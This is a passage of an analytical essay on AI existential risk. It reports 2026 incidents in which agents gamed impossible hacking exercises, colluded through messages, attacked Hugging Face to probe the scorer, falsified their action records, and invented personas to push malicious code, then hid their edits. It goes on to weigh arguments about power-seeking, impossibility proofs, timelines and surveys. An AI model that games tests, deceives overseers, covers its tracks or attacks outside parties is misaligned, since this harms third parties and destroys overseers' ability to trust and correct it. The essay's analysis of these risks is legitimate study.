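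OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a series of hacking exercises and meant each agent to work alone. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had a way to produce the correct answer to any exercise. However, the agents assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they tried to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, chiefly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never put that check in, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody.

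Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, break into an outside company or cover their tracks. They did these things as steps toward a passing score, much as we would expect from Bostrom's argument. The transcripts show agents recognising that the attack was outside their task and joining it anyway. Some ran experiments that put their own score at risk to get information for the others. They also worked on falsifying records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

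On the other hand, these were hacking exercises, so an agent that hacked something was doing roughly what OpenAI had asked, but against the wrong target. The agents were trying to get a test score, and their activity declined once many of their runs had ended. METR left much of the investigation's reading to AI tools that it calls often unreliable, and OpenAI's training of the models was outside its remit, so the cause of the behaviour remains unclear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outsiders would have to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to establish the cause.

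The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them over 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it. AISI has found no real-world harm from the attempts.

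By these counts, about one in five of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds. This is not a general failure rate, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public.

The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents treated the exercise as a fictional test, or how likely such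 behaviour is elsewhere. It sees no clear sign of anything similar in ordinary use.

The two incidents are fairly strong evidence that current systems, given a hard enough task, will sometimes use unauthorised methods, including deception. They provide much less evidence about whether systems would resist being shut down. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, and none of its agents had tried to break out of the sealed test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

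The argument for danger doesn't depend on AI agents acting of their own volition. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case did so. That may be right, but the essay also accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

### How would it actually win?

In his September post, Gary Marcus complains that nobody explains with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would wipe us out. His complaint concerns the later steps of the argument. He has held a similar view since at least June 2023, when he described how people might use AI to manipulate markets. In his scenario, Russia is wrongly blamed and the quarrel escalates into nuclear war. He thought such scenarios pretty serious but added, "Extinction? I don't know", according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says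 AI sage Marcus*.

Killing everyone would be difficult. People live all over the world, some in very remote places, and a disaster that killed 99% of us would leave around 80 million survivors. Those who fear AI often answer that a beginner can be sure a grandmaster will beat him at chess without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. The comparison has some force, but skill decides nearly everything in chess, while wars and epidemics also depend on luck, numbers and materials, so the cleverest side sometimes loses.

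The reply is stronger if the danger is lost control rather than extinction. In British India, a civil service of about a thousand men, backed by an army, governed some 300 million people without needing to kill them all. But British rule ended, and Marcus could fairly ask why rule by machines would be permanent. People who think it would be usually say that machines needn't age or die and could keep getting better at holding on to power, but nobody can test that claim yet.

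AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* treats the warnings as sincere but wrong. On this view, AI amplifies existing dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks, and the world should strengthen its defences against them instead of treating them as problems in the design of AI. Such defences would surely help against a misbehaving AI too. In the AISI case, a wary human reviewer stopped the malicious code. But "amplifier" is a poor description of the July agents, because no person had planned the attack on Hugging Face, which resulted from the agents' own search for a passing score.

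### Would a machine that needs us protect us?

Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, which could allow people to step in. They also think a superintelligence would recognise this dependence and try to preserve humanity, which would be as vital to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) answers that a superintelligence could probably get resources without willing help. It might make money on the financial markets or manipulate people online. The comparison with plants is not very comforting either, since we depend on plants and still clear forests. An AI that needed engineers to keep the power stations running would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them vote. Dependence makes sudden extinction less likely for as long as the economy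 needs human workers, but it offers less protection against a gradual loss of control, especially if people automate the remaining jobs themselves to save money.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems will seek power. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he examines mathematical results that seem to support Bostrom. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), proves that in certain simple environments most possible goals favour actions that keep many options open. Thorstad argues that such theorems fall well short of showing that real AI systems will try to disempower humanity. We can learn little about the goals that training produces by counting possible goals. The claim that power would be useful to a system is also much weaker than the claim that the system will go to any lengths to get it, just as few people rob banks even though money is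 useful in almost any career.

Defenders of the argument can reply that most people refrain from robbing banks because they think it wrong or because the police would probably catch them. An AI system might lack that scruple, and a very capable one might have little to fear from the police. This is a reasonable answer to the bank example, but it relies on the argument's other premises to show that training has failed to instil the scruple and that the system is that capable. Thorstad seems to be right that instrumental convergence can't establish the argument's conclusion by itself. The July incidents provide a little of the missing support because they involved real trained systems, though those systems sought access to a website and a scorer, which is very far from control of a country.

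### Blaming people, and trusting them to stop

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct two arguments that they found scattered through newspapers and interviews. One, based on human frailty, holds that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as careless design, malicious use or weak regulation. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce the danger from AI, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which superintelligence takes over. Mitchell's explanation of the Hugging Face attack would fit this argument well.

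Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks come from human failings, but they don't think the conclusion follows. We can work on both the failings and the extreme scenarios, and people may have to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also imagine separate groups of researchers who each act sensibly but whose results are dangerous when combined. A defender could call that a failure of coordination, and so a kind of frailty. But if every harm from technology counts as frailty, the argument's opening claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Finally, people may be unable to overcome their failings in time, and with superintelligence they might get only one attempt. For example, AISI's job is to test dangerous models, yet it sent out faulty prompts and admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as the models grew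 more capable.

The other argument relies on checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to build it, hand over the resources it needs, automate the economy, perhaps give it access to weapons, and then fail to turn it off. At each point they could stop. Steven Pinker, the psychologist, gave the shortest version when he wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.)

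Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, because a system that far exceeds us at planning and persuasion would be good at getting round them. Earlier checkpoints are more promising, and people who fear AI rely on them too. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development was an attempt to use one.

Pinker's advice works only if everybody follows it, including companies that expect to profit and governments that fear a rival. They would also have to know when they had reached the checkpoint, which is hard when researchers can't agree on what superintelligence is. An incident in July partly answered Schmidt's question. AISI staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been active since 25 July and the alert came on 28 July, from general security monitoring rather than from anyone watching the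 test. When a member of the public challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. So people can notice and turn the computers off, at least with systems that don't try to stop them. The checkpoint argument establishes that we would have chances to prevent a catastrophe, but not that we would take them. Carlsmith's second 40% is roughly a guess about whether we would.

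### From a rigged test to a lost future

These incidents fall far short of an existential catastrophe. To cause one, AI systems would have to hold on to an unwanted goal for months or years after a task had ended, prevail against people who knew what was happening and were trying to stop them, and control physical things such as power stations and factories. Neither incident showed any of this. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last we will get. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes the attack as a glimpse of what frightens people in Silicon Valley, but treats extinction as speculation that nobody can quantify.

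Bayes' rule explains how both reactions can be reasonable. Incidents like these are likely if AI is becoming uncontrollable, but they are also fairly likely if AI is just powerful software that people have set up badly. Suppose their probability is 80% in the first case and 40% in the second. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and someone who gave catastrophe a 5% chance should raise that to about 9.5%. Someone who thinks bad set-up explains nearly everything will choose a ratio close to 1 and hardly change their estimate.

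A panel of experts that WIRED consulted in November 2026 was divided along similar lines, judging by Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. Most thought safeguards were not keeping up with the technology. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said people often discuss extinction without quantified evidence, and she was more worried about unreliable AI being used to run nuclear systems. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, feared AI would help people make dangerous pathogens. Sayash Kapoor, who co-writes AI as Normal Technology, expected attackers to have a temporary advantage over cybersecurity staff. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems so that society had time to prepare.

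## Is human-level AI impossible, or negligibly likely soon?

The argument for danger depends on someone building a system far more capable than the agents of July 2026, and timeline sceptics doubt that anyone will. The boldest hold that no computer can ever match the human mind. Others accept that a computer could, but calculate that it almost certainly won't in the next couple of decades. The more cautious think only that today's methods are unsuited to building such a system, or that new technology spreads too slowly for sudden change.

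### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some true formulas. (A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite.) He showed how to construct a formula that means roughly "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved that formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, so the formula is true.

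In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against thinking machines. He reasoned that a machine is a formal system in physical form, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine can't produce as true but that we can see is true. He concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989, and later suggested that the brain relies on quantum effects that no ordinary computer could reproduce. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle.

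The weak step is the claim that we can see that the formula is true. We can see this only if we know that the machine is consistent, and nobody could check that for a machine as complicated as a brain. We can prove that *if* the machine is consistent then its formula is true, but the machine can prove that too. People also contradict themselves fairly often, so it's unclear that the human mind is consistent, as the comparison requires. Lucas wrote that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to thoughts like his. Gödel, however, did not believe that his theorems alone refuted the idea that the mind is a machine, and the logician Wesley Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, calls Penrose's inference a mistake.

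Even a sound version of the argument would offer little safety. The theorem applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, and chatbots often contradict themselves. A machine that could not recognise one peculiar formula about itself as true might still be excellent at chemistry. Lucas even allowed that we might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own. He would have denied that it was merely a machine, but that would not make it less dangerous.

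### Know-how, bodies and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a different objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time mostly tried to write down facts and rules for a computer to follow, and Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work like that. A learner driver changes gear at the speed his instructor told him to, but an experienced driver feels when to change and often can't state a rule. Dreyfus thought that much of what we know depends on having a body, with needs and a place in the world, so no list of rules could capture it.

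Dreyfus was largely right about the rules. Programs that relied on them proved brittle, and researchers turned to neural networks, which adjust millions or billions of numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples. This weakens his conclusion, because a machine can now learn a skill that nobody can put into words. In a 1992 edition of the book, he accepted that neural networks escaped his original objection, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Chatbots have neither, yet they generalise well enough to discuss almost any subject. His objection holds up better for physical skills, which the definition of human-level AI used here leaves out.

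Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, so a machine as intelligent as a person would need an adequate model of whatever produces human intelligence. But the brain is a complex system, like the weather. It constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts change the way they interact, and its circumstances never repeat exactly. Landgrebe and Smith say no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce what it does, and they expect none ever will.

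The best reply is that engineers may not need a model of the brain. Aircraft designers didn't have to model a pigeon, and a neural network can learn a task without anybody understanding how people do it. Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would not master human language, and ChatGPT came out a few months after their book. They can answer that a chatbot only imitates conversation, but chatbots do many jobs that seemed to require mastery of language. Their argument is more convincing as a reason to think superintelligence would have limits. If nobody can predict a society far ahead, a very clever machine can't either, and its plans to seize power might often go wrong.

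### A proof that learning is too hard

The most precise impossibility argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), by six cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They write that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

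The proof relies on the idea of an intractable problem, where the work grows explosively with the size of the input. If a method needs n² steps for an input of length n, an input of length 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it needs 2ⁿ steps, the same input takes about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a human. They give her flawless data, made up of pairs that each match a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The only limit is that her program must fit in the computer memory she has.

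She doesn't have to do very well, either. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. A program that picked at random would choose a human-like behaviour with probability |B_s|/|B|, where the bars mean the number of items in a set. Ingenia's program, A, has to beat that by a small margin:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if people might take any of four actions out of a hundred, choosing at random succeeds 4% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Ingenia needs to succeed only 4.01% of the time. Her method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success isn't negligible.

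The next step uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A solver receives a stream of examples, each a string of 0s and 1s with a label that is either 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and it must decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

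Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could use it by treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour. The solver would run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat random guessing, the solver would conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So, they conclude, Ingenia's fast method can't exist.

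In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the gap at the step where the solver borrows the method. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the solver needs one that works on examples from any source a computer can sample efficiently, including codes designed to look random. A method that works very well on human behaviour might still be useless on those codes. The proof uses the same letter for both kinds of data, which makes the switch between them hard to notice. It shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

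Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to another task. If we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, every step still works. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have been doing since 2012. It would also show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

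Repairing the proof would be hard. Someone would first have to define human behaviour mathematically, and might then look for some part of it that no machine could learn. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, for instance, no machine could predict the result without the key. But no other person could either, so this is hardly a failure of intelligence. Every learning method also favours some patterns over others, and a repaired proof would have to account for this. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suited images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a design that suits human behaviour equally well, and he doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is feasible.

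Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that the physical processes of evolution have already produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, either our existence is an extremely improbable accident or mathematicians are wrong about a basic assumption behind such proofs, that problems of this kind have no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that evolution had an easier task than Ingenia, because it did not have to reproduce a pattern of behaviour fixed in advance.

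That reply would help AI companies too, since they don't have to reproduce human behaviour either. AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Human-level AI only has to match people's results, and it may do so by inhuman methods. Even a correct proof about imitation would not rule that out.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that it is inevitable. But an event that is far from inevitable can still have a 30% chance of happening.

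### Ten steps to less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) think human-level AI is likely to arrive eventually and could threaten humanity's existence. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of training and, where the job needs one, a robot. They put the chance of reaching that by 2043 below 1%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI when they entered the essay in a competition run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

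They list ten things that must all happen, and estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Somebody finds a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% |
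| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds" and invite readers to substitute their own figures.

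The result is very sensitive to those figures. Ten steps at 58% each would also give about 0.4%, but at 80% each the product is about 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of good cheap robots, given human-level algorithms, is 60% or 80%, yet a modest shift like that in every step turns a negligible overall chance into a serious one.

Most of the pessimism comes from the five technical steps, whose probabilities multiply to about 1%. The chance of avoiding all five possible derailments is 38%. The lowest single figure, 16%, depends largely on a guess about how much computing the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report on the same question, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match the brain, which is at least 100,000 times less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow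 for an error of that size, but think it unlikely. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's estimate and raised the 16% to 80% would get 2% overall.

### When the steps depend on each other

This multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, even if the events aren't independent. But people may find this hard to imagine and give the probability without that assumption instead.

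An invented example shows how large the error can be. Imagine a 20% chance that AI is the sort of technology that advances easily, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance. There is an 80% chance that it advances with difficulty, and then each step has a 50% chance. Taken alone, every step has a probability of

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

Somebody who multiplied ten of these would get 0.4%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is

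0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.07,

or 7%. Each success is a sign that the technology is of the easy sort, so the steps after it become more likely. By the time nine have succeeded, the tenth has a chance of about 89%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake. They assume that a world on the way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than ours does. They also think such a world would have more wars and stricter regulation, because governments would be frightened, so in their view the dependence between steps partly lowers the odds. That is reasonable, but the technical steps seem likely to help one another more than they assume in their estimates of 16% and 46%. AI that had mastered most engineering could work on cheaper software and better robots.

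They also tried to allow for unfamiliar routes, and kept each step general enough to cover many designs. Some steps may still be avoidable. For example, AI that learned as slowly as a human apprentice could be valuable if its owners could then copy it a million times, and a war might speed up military AI development instead of stopping it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's final estimate is low partly because it includes a 30% chance that government regulation derails AI development. Someone who uses the essay to argue that governments should leave AI alone can't consistently rely on that 30%.

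### What has happened since 2023

Self-driving cars provide the clearest test so far of the essay's reasoning. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called self-driving far easier than human-level AI, and pointed out that the leading company, Waymo, had still not matched human drivers after 14 years. They thought it "not obvious" that AI would match human drivers on cost and quality by 2043. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Its researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. This is good evidence about the quality of Waymo's driving, but not about its cost.

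The essay also cites a project that had spent over a decade trying to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons, and still couldn't get the simulated worm to crawl or eat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this as a sign that something was missing from the algorithms. They may be right about worms, but language models got much better at mathematics and programming without anyone first getting the worm simulation to work, so we can't infer much about which tasks are easy for engineers from which are easy for evolution.

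No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI so far, but three years out of twenty provide little evidence about rare events. Nobody can yet test the $25 figure directly, because no system does nearly all human work at any price.

The larger problem is that the 0.4% is for a different event from the one Hubinger fears. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that a superhuman AI that was too expensive for ordinary work would not count as transformative AGI. They also say that cost is irrelevant to a catastrophe an AI would need to cause only once, such as by designing a weapon that could kill everyone. Human-level AI that does intellectual tasks in a laboratory doesn't require robots, and perhaps doesn't require a low price or a huge number of chips either. Leaving out those three requirements and multiplying the other seven figures gives about 9%. This is only a rough adaptation, since they chose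 their figures for another purpose, but it is more than twenty times their 0.4%.

### Are today's methods the wrong kind?

Many AI researchers expect human-level AI eventually but doubt that present methods will produce it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches (using larger models, more data and more computing power) would lead to AGI.

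LeCun has argued for years that language models don't learn everything that human-level intelligence requires. They learn chiefly by predicting the next word in a text, but he thinks an intelligent system also needs a world model, an internal picture of how things work that lets it foresee the results of its actions. In September 2026 he still thought language models weren't a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

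Guerzhoy points out that an argument like LeCun's is about learning, even though it sounds like a claim about what language models could ever be. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough neural network could contain a world model, but whether it can learn one from text is an open question. There is some small-scale evidence that it can. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered that representation, the network's choice of moves changed to match. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so it is much simpler to model than a kitchen or a war.

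Marcus puts more weight on reliability. In June 2025 researchers at Apple tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed on large ones. Marcus's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* concludes that language models can't be trusted to carry out a procedure as problems become more complex and less like their training data. Defenders replied that the full answers were too long for the models to write out, since a tower of twelve discs takes at least 4,095 moves. Marcus calls this a partial truth that doesn't explain the overall pattern of failures. He also grants that humans make poor calculators, and a person writing out 4,095 moves would probably make a mistake too. A model that can write and run a short program can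 solve the puzzle at any practical size. A psychologist may care a great deal whether that counts as the model's own ability, but it hardly matters to someone worried about what the model might do.

### What the tests have measured

The researchers in the 76% gave their opinion before most of the measured progress of 2025 and 2026. METR tracks that progress by giving models tasks, mostly in software, and recording how long each task takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. By May METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and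 warned that measurements beyond 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from about three to seven months, depending on the period. At four months per doubling, a 16-hour horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in about 14 months. At seven months per doubling, it would take about two years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. The horizon also assumes a 50% success rate, which is low for real work. A model with an even chance of completing each stage of a project with five 16-hour stages, and nobody to correct it, would complete the whole project about 3% of the time.

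Two other tests have moved even faster. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of about 0.5% for AI when it launched the games in March 2026, and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. On its hardest tier the best score was about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

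These scores are not percentages of human intelligence. A score measures the model together with the software around it. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, it scored 99.9% with different software, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory. Tests can also contain mistakes, and Epoch had to correct FrontierMath after finding errors affecting 42% of the problems. Finally, a test needs answers that somebody can mark quickly, so it leaves out much of what a manager or a scientist does in a year, such as noticing that a project is aimed at the wrong question.

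The writer Ramez Naam asks about this gap in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). On his reading, OpenAI's models have shown flat results on the company's real research tasks while their scores elsewhere rose sharply. If that continues, it would be good evidence that the tests measure something narrower than the ability to do research, and it would weaken the case for AI that rapidly improves itself. It gives less support to the view that the methods have stopped working altogether. Models have improved enormously at unfamiliar games and difficult mathematics since the survey, so a prediction made in early 2025 of a general halt would have been wrong.

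The developers also kept changing their methods. Recent systems learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, use other software, and spend more computing time on hard questions. The survey's respondents might not have counted all of this as scaling up current approaches. The 76% could therefore be right about pure scaling, and human-level AI could still arrive within ten years.

### The slow spread of new technology

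In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect AI's effects to arrive slowly. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from getting people and firms to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Hospitals, for example, need evidence that a tool is safe before they rely on it, and some of that evidence comes only from years of cautious use. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also rearranged the building and the work.

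The slowest stage of a process limits how much AI can speed it up. If a new drug takes ten years, six of them spent on trials in patients, then AI that did everything else in an afternoon would still leave six years of trials. The drug would arrive less than twice as fast.

Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiology fits the pattern. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would overtake them within five years. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite his prediction as a warning.

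The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people have adopted chatbots much faster than earlier inventions, often without waiting for their employers' approval. More importantly, it argued, AI that could do AI research would not need the rest of the economy to adopt it first. A company could run thousands of copies in its own data centre, where there are no patients and few regulators, and the copies could work on their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research has slow stages too, because experiments need computing power and someone has to check whether the results hold up outside the laboratory. It is uncertain how much those stages would slow progress, but Naam's reading of OpenAI's research tasks gives the sceptics some support.

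The two groups later wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until somebody built a much stronger form of AGI, which would not be normal if it came soon. So they mostly disagree about when such a system will exist, and we can't determine that from the history of electric motors.

Slow adoption does reduce some dangers. An AI system can't seize factories that it doesn't yet run, and each slow stage gives people time to notice faults. But a system could be dangerous before most offices adopt it. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a company's own tests, before they had spread anywhere.

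### Below 1%, or probably not soon?

Anyone who puts the probability of human-level AI by 2036 below 1% needs an argument that rules out nearly every route to it. A proof of impossibility would be enough for someone almost certain that the proof is sound and that it covers performing tasks as well as imitating people, but none of the four impossibility arguments comes close to justifying that certainty.

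Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a better reason for a probability that small, but only for cheap AI that does nearly all work, including physical labour. Someone who accepts their ten estimates should put the chance of transformative AGI by 2036 below 0.4%, since the earlier deadline leaves less time for each invention. The same person could consistently assign a chance of several per cent to human-level AI that runs only in a few data centres.

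Doubts about present methods, together with the slow spread of technology, justify thinking that human-level AI will probably not arrive soon, but the chance that it will could still be quite large. Suppose a sceptic gives today's methods only a 10% chance of reaching human level by 2036, and gives some new method an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. To get below 1%, she would have to give each about half a per cent, and be as doubtful about methods nobody has tried as about the ones she has studied. LeCun's own career is a reason to be less doubtful about new methods. He left Meta and started a company to build AI with world models, so if he is right about what language models lack, he may also help supply it.

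## What odds do researchers and forecasters give, and how far can they be trusted?

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will overtake humans and how badly that might end. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Another 1,580 answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

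The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's expected dates. There are also two smaller polls. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk questioned attendees, and 59 of them, many of them leaders in AI safety, agreed to have their answers published. In October the technology site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

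| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | What had to happen | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers, in subsets | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| | | | The same for every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers, in subsets | Every task | 2042 |
| | | | Every occupation | 2098 |
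| Summit survey | February 2026 | 59 people working on existential risk | Machines can do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained human | No median: 22% say it already does, 44% expect it within five years, 4% say never |

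### Sixty-nine years between two questions

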